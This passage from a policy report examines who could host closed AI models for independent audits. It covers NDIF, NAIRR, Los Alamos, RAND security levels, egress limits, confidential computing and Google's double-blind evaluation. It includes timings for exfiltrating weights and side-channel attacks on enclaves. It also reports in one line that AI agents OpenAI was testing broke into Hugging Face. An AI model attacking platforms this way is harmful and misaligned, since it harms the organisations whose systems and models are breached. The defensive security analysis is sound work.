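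The paper also compares NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run a few layers of a model. The two took about the same time to run an unmodified model, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment altered the model's internals. Petals had to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back, while NDIF made the change on the server. Making changes on the server also suits a secret model, because activations can stay there unless the experiment requires sending them out.

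In a final test, between one and 100 simulated users asked for the output of a random layer of an eight-billion-weight model. The typical response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, as expected from a queue, and response times became less predictable. All the requests were tiny, with prompts of at most 24 words, so the test doesn't show how long someone would wait behind a colleague training an add-on to a much larger model. Evaluators with a deadline should ask for reserved time or their own copy.

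NDIF's developers ran all these tests themselves, and none of the published timings is for a model larger than 70 billion weights.

### Bau's proposal for neutral hosts

David Bau, the computer scientist who directs NDIF, argues in a memo dated 4 July, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), that both usual ways of releasing a model cause problems. Independent researchers can't study how a closed model works, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. His example of the second problem is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children after its developer published the weights.

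Bau's alternative is to let researchers examine and modify a model without having a copy of it. Several organisations would run hosts that accepted the same kind of request, forming a network that the memo calls a "fabric". Some hosts would offer closed-model developers technical protection against theft, including caps on how much data users could download. Others would be "disinterested third parties" that both developers and their customers could trust with their secrets. The memo says the National Science Foundation's service would at first be "a neutral host".

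The service was first meant to help academics experiment on large open-weight models. The same standards were eventually meant to support safety audits and work with industry. Bau calls the first service a pilot for possible commercial or regulatory versions.

The memo uses "neutral" mainly in a commercial sense. A company that adapts someone else's model may not want to hand its training data to the model's developer, which could become a competitor. A host that doesn't sell models has no such conflict of interest, which is a good reason to trust it with custody. But the memo doesn't discuss who would choose the evaluators or whether the developer could stop them from publishing, so a host could meet Bau's description while leaving both decisions to the developer.

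Bau lists automatic model updates, made when someone discovers a new risk, as one benefit of a shared fabric. These would protect ordinary users, but an update in the middle of an audit could cause the same problem as in the 2020 election studies, when Meta changed its feed during an experiment. A host would need to keep a fixed copy for the evaluators even if it updated the version that everyone else used.

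Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who include Bau, also suggest that companies could offer this kind of access in their own products. They call the lack of closed models a key limitation of NDIF and say companies could technically support the system while keeping their weights secret. NDIF's server software is open, so a developer could run its own version. Outsiders would get deeper access than they have now, but the developer would still decide who gets access and could change the model without telling them.

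### What NDIF hosts in 2026

NDIF is now in regular use, but only for open-weight models. In mid-2026 NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four language models.

| Model | Number of weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Warm |

"Hot" seems to mean that the model is in memory, and "warm" that NDIF can load it on request. Limited memory would explain why some models are only warm. NDIF's largest machine has eight processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes and DeepSeek R1 needs 671 even at one byte per weight, so the machine can't hold both. NDIF also has six smaller machines with four processors each.

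The choice of models is wider than this list. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows an image generator and gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and says that users can have models loaded on demand. On-demand loading may matter more than the hardware for keeping research up to date, because Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

None of the models NDIF names is closed. NDIF contrasts its service with the commercial services for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which give users only black-box access. More than two years after Bau's memo, the academic research part of the plan exists, but not the part for closed models.

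NDIF's computing is free and available to people in education and research who have an account and either a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* describes access more broadly, with all the models "open for public use". Its three main steps are to install NNsight, register for a key and open a sample notebook. NDIF also has a web application for people who don't write code. Researchers anywhere can run NNsight itself on their own hardware.

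It is harder to tell how much people use the service. NDIF reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online discussion group. Many of those papers may have used NNsight only on a local machine, without NDIF. The figures don't include active users, requests or waiting times, all of which an owner considering NDIF as a host would need.

Official descriptions differ slightly on how far the project has got. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 article about a US programme that gives researchers access to AI computing, says NDIF "will provide" insight into language models. NDIF's own site says the service is available now, and its published model list and sign-up process support that.

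### How NDIF compares with a data enclave

NDIF controls the copy of the model that its users work on, as ICPSR controls the data in its enclave, but NDIF does very little of an archive's other work.

| Task | ICPSR's virtual enclave | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the owner | The owner signs a deposit agreement. | The model's published licence applies. |
| Checking people | A university signs for each researcher. | Users create an account. |
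| Checking projects | Staff approve each application. | The sign-up steps include no project review. |
| Bringing in code | Staff read it first. | The server runs it after checking the user's key. |
| Taking out results | Staff review every file. | The server returns saved values automatically. |
| Publication | Researchers must cite the data and report their papers. | NDIF asks users to cite it and report their papers. |

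NDIF's light procedures are reasonable because anyone can download Llama 3.1, so vetting the people who want to study it or inspecting what they take away would be pointless. The light procedures also let NDIF respond in seconds, while an enclave takes days. But because the procedures are so light, NDIF's record is evidence that remote experiments work, not that NDIF could keep a model secret.

Vetting would be the easiest of the missing functions to add. A host could accredit evaluators in advance, as Britain does for users of government data, and give only them a key to a closed model. A deposit agreement would take longer because the developer's lawyers would have to approve it, but the archives' agreements provide a starting point.

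Output review is much harder. Even GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, has 12 layers that each produce 768 numbers for every fragment of text. A researcher who saved every layer's output for a ten-fragment prompt would take away 92,160 numbers, and reviewers have no equivalent of a minimum cell size for deciding which of them are safe to release.

The host could instead ask evaluators to do more of the analysis on the server. Someone testing whether a model internally represents a statement as false could train a detector there and download only its accuracy. Staff could then read the code and check one number. Larger downloads would need a specific reason. These limits would slow evaluators down, particularly early in a project when they don't know what they are looking for. The host should therefore let them look at detailed results inside the enclave before deciding what to take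 out.

A closed model would also raise a problem that data archives rarely have, because writing an experiment in NNsight requires an outline of the model's layers. The outline gives their number, type and size, which developers often keep secret. A developer would have to show evaluators the outline under a confidentiality agreement, or give them a simplified map that hid the dimensions but still let them refer to each layer. The map would be safer for the developer, but an evaluator might miss a component it left out.

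The model would also need to work with the host's software. NNsight is for models written in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. A developer using another framework would have to convert its model, and evaluators would want evidence that the converted version gave the same answers as the original.

NDIF's team page lists Bau, four other lead investigators from Northeastern and a small group of engineers and outreach staff. An advisory board of 11 people from universities and computing centres helps with strategy. No AI company has a seat on the board, which eases concern about influence from developers. But Bau and some others on the team also study AI models, and a neutral host is supposed to be neither the owner nor a researcher. People who run the server could see a rival group's experiments before publication. For an audit, the host should have operators who don't do research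 on the model. It should also keep a log of every request, and neither the developer nor competing researchers should be able to read the log without permission.

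## Using public computing centres to host closed models

NDIF gets some of its computing through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NAIRR gives American researchers and teachers access to AI tools that their own institutions lack. It is an obvious candidate for hosting closed models because it is public and national and already works with several leading AI developers. But NSF set it up to share out resources, not to guard companies' secrets.

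### How NAIRR works

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to plan the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). According to NSF, Congress wanted 12 experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The members included Julia Lane, who had helped build NORC's enclave. The task force delivered its final plan in January 2023. It proposed building NAIRR in phases and set out the resource's administration, policies and security. That October, President Biden gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 (NSF).

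The pilot is becoming a permanent service. In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF counts more than 800 research projects. Thirteen other federal agencies and 28 companies, charities and other bodies have contributed.

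The computers that researchers use belong to "resource providers", which are companies and federally funded organisations, rather than to the operations centre. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out spending the centre's award on buying or running them. The award, about $7 million a year, pays for a website where researchers request resources, and for training, user support and coordination. If a developer deposited a model with NAIRR, the weights would therefore be stored on one provider's machines, and the developer would need an agreement with that provider.

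Under the pilot's rules, as set out in ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, researchers who apply by the 15th of a month get a decision by the end of it, and an award lasts 12 months. That speed would suit an evaluator much better than SecureLab's wait of three or four months. But the reviewers are deciding who should get computing time, so their approval is little evidence that a researcher can be trusted to work on a system that holds a developer's weights.

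One strand of the programme, NAIRR Secure, is closer to an enclave. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead it, and it handles data that only approved researchers may use. Most contributions to it are for medical research. Datavant offered $2.6 million worth of access to tools for linking records without exposing the people in them, and Palantir, whose software runs at the National Institutes of Health, is also a contributor. NSF describes the strand as "exploring" secure environments, so it may not yet offer a standard service. Staff who can keep patient records from leaking would bring useful experience to a model host, but would still have to learn how to review activations.

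### What access to models NAIRR gives

"Model access" can mean three things at NAIRR, and only one of them involves closed models.

| Resource | Examples from the pilot | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | $24 million of NVIDIA cloud computing, $20 million of Microsoft credits, time on federal supercomputers | Run any model whose weights the evaluator already has |
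| Open models | Support for research on Meta's Llama models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI | Read and change the model's internals |
| Credits for companies' interfaces | Up to $1 million from OpenAI, access to Claude for 10 researchers | Send questions and read answers |

FedScoop reported that OpenAI set aside its $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Researchers could use the credits to test a closed model from the outside, but only while OpenAI kept supplying them. Anthropic's offer was for research related to climate change. Microsoft's contribution also included access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's own cloud service. In all these cases, the weights are not moved, and the researcher gets an account that a paying customer could also have.

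These gifts don't always last. A 2026 presentation by the NAIRR Pilot lists the clouds of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google under "On Pause", without giving a reason. NVIDIA's contribution had been the largest single one of computing with a published value. Anthropic and OpenAI were still on the list of model services. A researcher can usually move an ordinary project to another cloud, but an evaluator halfway through an audit can't move a secret model without the developer's consent.

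### Proposals to use NAIRR for audits

One of the four goals NSF gives NAIRR is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust", which audits of closed models would serve. However, the duties NSF set for the operations centre don't include holding a company's model weights, so the goal implies a role in audits at most.

Bau's plan for neutral hosts addresses audits more directly, but its only connection to NAIRR is that NDIF now uses NAIRR's computing. Someone who wants NAIRR to host closed models can cite NSF's goal and Bau's plan, but neither commits NSF to doing it.

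### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The nearest precedent for hosting a closed model on a public computer is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its "o-series" reasoning models on the machine. Joshua Keating, who visited a year later for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed guards, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases.

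Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, and on 28 August it announced that o3 was running there for national security work. This work includes research on the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share Venado, which has no connection to the wider internet.

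The hosting of o3 at Los Alamos is good evidence that a developer will let valuable weights leave its own buildings. Los Alamos called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, so the company was still selling it. OpenAI also accepted that the copy would run on a computer it didn't own, on a network its staff presumably can't access from their own offices. A developer that refuses all outside hosting can no longer argue that no developer allows it.

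The developer could fairly reply that few hosts resemble Los Alamos. A university can't offer the security of a nuclear weapons site, and most auditors can't offer the benefits OpenAI got in return. The company described the agreement as a chance to support the government and give some of the country's best scientists access to its models. Those scientists are customers who want the model to help with their work, and they have no reason to publish a report on its failures that might delay OpenAI's next product.

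The model's users also seem to have shallow access. Keating was not allowed to question the model himself, but by all accounts its users type requests at their desks much as other people use ChatGPT. An auditor with a user's login would have only black-box access, which OpenAI could provide remotely.

Before the agreement, Los Alamos staff had worked with OpenAI to assess whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon (OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025)). The laboratory and OpenAI also developed tests of how scientists could safely use AI in a laboratory (OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025)). Los Alamos therefore has both the machine and people who know how to look for dangerous abilities. But it did this work as OpenAI's partner, and an audit would need evaluators whom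 OpenAI had not chosen.

### Who controls the weights on Venado

Los Alamos has the copy, but the public announcements only partly explain who controls it. For the nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. This gives the company some influence over how people use the model, but it is not clear whether it can veto a use or only advise against one. Microsoft was also to help with the deployment, but OpenAI did not explain its role.

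The announcements leave open several matters that a deposit agreement would normally settle:

- whether the laboratory's staff may copy the weights, fine-tune the model or read its activations
- whether OpenAI can demand the weights back, and how it would confirm that the laboratory had deleted them
- who would pay if someone stole them
- whether a user who found a serious fault could publish it

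The last of these would be difficult even if OpenAI had no objection. The government normally has to clear information before it leaves a classified network, so an evaluator would need permission from officials as well as from the host's reviewers.

In December 2025 OpenAI and the Department of Energy signed a broader memorandum about working together. It leaves the terms of particular projects to later agreements, so it doesn't fill these gaps.

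Outsiders cannot even be entirely sure which model Los Alamos has. The laboratory's announcement names o3, but an otherwise almost identical one from the nuclear security agency that oversees it (NNSA, 2025) refers only to "o-series" models. The difference hardly matters to a physicist, but an auditor would need to know the exact version and whether the laboratory's copy had the same safeguards as the public product.

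### Argonne's service and the commercial clouds

In 2025, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, launched something closer to an ordinary AI service, for open scientific research. Its computing centre, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), runs the models on its own machines, including one with NVIDIA processors and another built by SambaNova, a maker of AI hardware. ALCF does not list the models, but they are presumably open-weight, since the centre runs them without their developers.

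Researchers at eight other national laboratories can log in with their existing work accounts. A gateway receives each request and checks that the machines aren't overloaded, then separate software sends the work to a suitable machine. Users therefore never need direct access to the computer that holds the model. A host for closed weights would want the same separation, with much stricter limits on what the gateway could return.

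In one test, researchers sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished about 40 per cent sooner than if they had set up each model by hand. That would help evaluators with a deadline. However, the centre itself reported the figure, and the researchers were asking ordinary questions. The service's published description doesn't mention access to activations like NDIF's.

ALCF's main argument for running its own service is that companies can change their models without notice. Auditors need a fixed copy for the same reason. ALCF's service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's interface. If a host for closed models did the same, evaluators could more easily compare the deposited copy with the public product.

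Developers already let other companies run their closed models. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic's Claude through theirs, and Google offers a version of Gemini that runs on machines in customers' own buildings. Developers therefore already write contracts for outside custody, which would be a better starting point for their lawyers than a survey archive's licence.

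Cloud companies would make poor neutral hosts, however. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested in a developer whose models they sell, and all three also build their own AI models. An audit that found problems could cost the host money or embarrass a competitor. Customers also normally see only a model's answers, not its internals. A cloud company might still supply the machines for an audit if a separate body controlled admission, output review and the right to publish, and if encrypted hardware kept the company's staff from accessing the weights.

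### Legal authority

A public centre would need the power to hold a company's trade secrets and to make commitments to the company in return. NAIRR's operations centre could admit evaluators and keep records of their projects, but it could not run the machine that held the model under its present award. NSF has left room to add to the centre's duties in a later phase. For now, a supercomputing centre that provides resources to NAIRR would have to sign the deposit agreement, and its lawyers would have to decide how much of the risk of theft to accept.

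San Diego and Texas are state universities, so the public can request many of their records. Disclosure laws commonly protect trade secrets, but a contract can't override those laws. A developer's lawyers would want to know how the university would answer a request for an audit's files. The developer and the university should settle this before the weights arrive, because journalists and competitors would have good reasons to request those files.

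NAIRR would also need to adjust what it discloses about projects. The pilot's website publishes each project's title, lead researcher and a summary. In an audit, the public would benefit from knowing who was testing a model, but if the summary described the tests, the developer could prepare its model for them. The centre could publish the evaluators' names at the start of the audit and the test plan at the end.

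### Security clearance

A developer may ask for a classified site like Los Alamos, which would solve one problem but create others. Officials decide who gets a security clearance, so the government would control who could use the site. Many good evaluators are foreign citizens or work abroad, and others would not accept limits on what they could publish. NAIRR already limits access to researchers based in the United States.

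An intermediate level of security would suit most audits better. The centre could keep the model on an isolated machine in a locked room, vet the few administrators who could reach it, and require two of them to approve any copying. Evaluators would work through a gateway and not need clearance, because they would never hold the weights. The centre would send only the most dangerous tests, such as those about nuclear or biological weapons, to a classified site. Some developers will say this is not enough for their newest model, and a centre without a record of keeping such secrets would struggle to persuade them otherwise.

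### Reserved capacity

Supercomputing centres normally try to keep their machines busy, which makes it awkward to leave processors free for an audit that might begin next month. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 15 of the larger processors described earlier, before anyone runs an experiment. If evaluators have to queue with other users, such as climate scientists, they could lose much of their 20 business days.

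Researchers can also lose computing capacity they already use. When Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network, as it had always intended, it cut off a number of research projects that were using the machine. According to Vox, this loss of access was a major reason for planning two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build them.

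An audit host should guarantee in writing that evaluators can use the machine until they have published, and for some time afterwards in case a disputed test needs repeating. It could lend the processors to other users between audits, as long as it wipes them first and can take them back at a few days' notice.

### Protection from political direction

A publicly owned host has no shareholders, but it answers to ministers and officials, who have their own interests in AI. The US government buys advanced models, promotes the AI industry, and sometimes decides who may use the industry's products. Because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A federal host might come under pressure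 to give the officials making such decisions an audit's findings or the model itself.

NAIRR has already survived one change of president. Biden's order started the pilot, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended the operations centre. However, the centre's continued funding depends partly on what NSF calls "NAIRR priorities", and federal staff oversee its work. Its deputy director describes it as aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up science with AI. These arrangements are acceptable for a service that allocates computing time, but they would leave an auditor of politically important companies too dependent on the goodwill of whoever is in office.

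Political disputes can also affect public supercomputers. In February 2026 NSF said it would transfer a supercomputing centre in Wyoming from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) to another operator, which it had not yet named. The administration had already announced that it intended to dismantle NCAR. According to YubaNet (2026), more than 4,000 researchers at 575 universities used the machine, and NSF gave instructions to keep it running for them. Climate scientists might hardly notice such a change, but if the centre hosted a closed model, the transfer would put the developer's weights in the hands of an organisation it had never agreed to trust.

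Companies could also exert pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all contributed to NAIRR, and private partners have a forum for giving feedback to NSF and the operations centre. A company unhappy with an audit could quietly reduce its contribution. NSF also requires a forum for users, with an elected chair and board and some independence from the centre. Evaluators could usefully raise complaints there, but the forum has no power over the funding.

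A public centre could protect itself with a few rules, preferably in a statute:

- It receives the money for each audit in advance, so nobody can stop the work by cutting next year's budget.
- A board that neither the government nor the developers control appoints the evaluators.
- Officials may not use the deposited weights for any other purpose, or delay a report because it is embarrassing.
- If the operator changes, the developer may have its weights deleted instead of transferred, once the current tests have finished.

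Officials would probably object most to waiting for the results, since a security agency would want to hear about a dangerous ability before anyone else. The deposit agreement's clause on dangerous findings could give the agency an early warning. The warning should cover only those findings, and the agency should have no power to change the rest of the report.

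## Protecting weights and test questions on someone else's machine

Rules and contracts can restrain the people who run a host, but they can't stop a thief. A developer that deposits a closed model mainly fears that someone will copy the weights, which are expensive to produce but cheap to use. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A later RAND report adds that design know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

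Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them. The questions may then end up in training data, perhaps by accident, and the next model may score well because it was trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Some questions, such as a government's questions about biological weapons, are also dangerous in themselves.

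A host has to protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's secrets. This is unsurprising, since developers usually set the terms of access.

### How secure a host would have to be

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

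| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, and a security test by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Machines used for nothing else, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
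| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limits on output built into the hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, lists requirements for it, but that is not evidence that anyone has met them.

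RAND wrote these levels for AI companies and didn't rate universities. A well-run university computing centre could plausibly reach SL2, which mostly requires good standard practice. SL3 would be much harder because it requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of the organisation's staff if that is more, background checks on everyone, and frequent attacks by skilled testers. It also rules out machines shared with other organisations, so a host couldn't put the weights on an ordinary part of a shared supercomputer.

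RAND requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. This is a more useful test for a host than the SL3 rule that no third-party service may have access to the weights. Read literally, that rule would exclude any outside host, but RAND also intends its levels to cover models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises.

It is still a demanding test, because a deposited model is an extra copy, and a thief who can't get into the developer's building may find it easier to steal the one held at the university. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" in its list of 38 ways to attack a developer.

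However, developers' own security is not always very high. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were well below that. Thiergart helps lead a project on SL5, but the estimate was informal and developers have had a year and a half to improve since. The estimate suggests that SL3 is a reasonable minimum for a host. A university would have the best chance of reaching SL3 by hiring a specialist security firm and protecting one isolated machine rather than a whole computing centre.

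A host that kept models from several developers would also be a more attractive target than any one developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Most of the models there are public, but the break-in shows that AI agents can attack a platform that holds other organisations' models. Government evaluators have had to improve their defences too. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an update on recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

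### Limiting how much data can leave

Weights are unusually large for something worth stealing. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per weight. This size lets a host protect the weights with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave per second, day or year. The limit works even if an attacker has full control of the machine, as long as it covers every connection and the attacker can't change it.

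The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. At 1 megabyte (MB) per second, copying a 2 TB model takes 23 days. At 100 kilobytes (kB) per second, it takes 231 days, so the host has much longer to notice.

A thief may not need the full file, though. RAND warns that a copy with each weight rounded to four bits, a quarter of the usual size, may still work well, and that even part of a model may be dangerous. It advises hosts to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the model's full size.

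| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 100 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 2 TB | 23 days | 231 days |
| Every weight, rounded to four bits | 500 GB | 6 days | 58 days |
| RAND's cautious assumption | 200 GB | 2 days | 23 days |

The last row is a concern because evaluators with 20 business days have the model for about four weeks, and a connection running constantly at 100 kB per second could carry 242 GB in that time. The host therefore needs to limit the total data transferred as well as the speed.

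RAND suggests that at SL3, researchers could run any code they liked on the weights if the data leaving each year came to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size, which is 20 GB for a 2 TB model. But RAND also suggests giving up to 50 researchers a quota of 1 GB a month each. If they all used their quotas, they would take out 600 GB a year, 30 times the limit. A host should set the total first and then divide it among the users.

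The same cap slows down honest work. Consider a model with 126 layers, each producing 16,384 activations for every token. At two bytes per activation, saving all of them takes:

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = about 4.1 MB per token

The activations for a 1,000-token passage, about 750 words, would take 4.1 GB. Downloading them at 100 kB per second would take more than 11 hours and use up a fifth of the yearly 20 GB. Someone comparing honest and dishonest answers might want the activations for thousands of such passages.

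The egress cap would hardly affect an evaluator who only reads the model's answers, since 1,000 tokens of text come to about 4 kB. Egress limits therefore restrict almost entirely those who want white-box access, who are also the most likely to need an outside host.

Evaluators can shorten downloads considerably by taking only the activations they need. A single layer's activations for 1,000 tokens are about 33 MB, which takes five and a half minutes to download. Evaluators can also analyze the data on site. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes putting approved researchers' servers beside the machines that hold the weights. One limit would apply to data moving between the two, and another to data leaving the site. Researchers could then analyze large sets of activations locally and take away only a graph.

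Text can be compressed further. Redwood Research suggests keeping a weaker model, whose loss the developer could accept, on both sides of the limit. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so the host needs to send only the corrections. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) also finds that language compresses extremely well and notes that weights generally don't, so defenders could set tighter limits without cutting off users. This would help a company with millions of customers more than it would help an auditor downloading activations.

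The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how well egress limits work. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not get in the way of legitimate users, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Redwood Research's proposal, which wasn't written by a security specialist, gives a 25 per cent chance that the limits would cheaply force thieves to break into the building. At least one developer, Anthropic, uses such limits. It said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary controls on the data leaving its secure systems, which can block suspicious traffic. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make stealing the weights much harder, so they presumably weren't low enough then.

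An egress limit protects only large secrets. It doesn't stop an intruder from using the model on the host's own machine, or from taking a short description of how the developer built it. It doesn't protect the evaluator's test questions either, because 1,000 questions of 500 characters each take up half a megabyte, which could be copied out in five seconds at 100 kB per second.

### Confidential computing and attestation

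Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or crossing a network. But a computer normally has to decrypt the file to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted even in the computer's memory, using keys that the machine's operator can't see. Google, which sells the service, describes it as protecting "data in use" (Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*). Engineers call the protected area a "secure enclave", but it is a feature of a chip and differs from the enclaves that data archives run.

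In the protection Trask and colleagues describe, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. For each protected session, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt the memory and destroys that key when the session ends.

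The signing key makes attestation possible. As the machine starts up, each layer of software records a hash of the next layer before running it, and the chip signs a report listing the hashes. Before sending data, a user requests this report and includes a random number. The report has to contain the same number, so nobody can fool her with an old report. If the hashes match those of the software she expects, she sends her data.

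Hashes are of little use to her unless she knows which software they identify. The developers therefore publish source code that always builds into exactly the same file. Anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes, so a single honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution.

Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because nobody outside the company can inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. In principle, the machine's operator would need the manufacturer's help to cheat, but attackers have sometimes found other ways in. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list earlier attacks on such chips, including some that worked out secrets from side effects of a computation and some that deliberately caused hardware errors. They argue that these failures helped the technology for ordinary processors mature, but the version for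 graphics processors was still in public testing when they wrote in 2024.

### Hiding each side's secrets from the other

Confidential computing was designed to protect one customer from the company that owns the machine, but an audit has two customers who also want protection from each other. The classic example is two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that takes both figures, names the richer person and deletes everything. Each uses the attestation to check that the machine is running that program before sending a figure.

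This works because both millionaires can read the program. In an audit, the code that runs the model may contain the developer's trade secrets, and the code that scores the answers may reveal the evaluator's methods. If neither side can read the other's code, neither can be sure that the other's code won't copy its secrets and send them out.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. Software checks the hidden parts against the list and certifies the result. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't send her test questions anywhere, even though she doesn't know what it calculates.

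### The evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of a closed commercial model by this method. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the test "double-blind" because the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Google could not see the questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

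The method has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and any scoring code.
2. One of them rents a machine with confidential computing and starts it. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
3. Both ask the machine for its signed list of hashes and check it.
4. If they need to, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
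5. Both upload their real files and code, with parts of the code blacked out if they wish.
6. Each reads what the other has left visible, checks the certificate for the hidden parts, and approves the code or refuses it.
7. Once both have approved, the machine runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

AVERI used questions that MLCommons had held in reserve and no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's institute used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

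The test ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor that encrypts main memory and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor that supports confidential computing. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the H100. They didn't publish their own measurement, or say how many questions the evaluators asked or how long the run took.

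They also didn't publish any scores, so the public can't learn from the evaluation whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. It did show that a large developer, a government institute and a non-profit could agree to put real secrets into the same machine and get answers out. That had not happened before, and Google's lawyers and security staff had to approve it.

### What the evaluators still had to take on trust

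Trask and colleagues admit several weaknesses, most of which leave the evaluators more exposed than Google. The method requires the hidden code to be built from open, approved functions. Google's code for running Gemini uses proprietary ones, and replacing them would have been too much work for the project, so some of the code couldn't be inspected or checked against the list of approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. There is no evidence that the code leaked anything, but the evaluators have to take Google's statement that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" partly on trust.

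The attestation, a report on what the machine was running, had a similar problem. Google's services signed and verified it, so Google was vouching for the machine used to test its own model. Google publishes the source code of the operating system, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But they can't rebuild the exact file and compare hashes, because the build requires Google's private signing keys.

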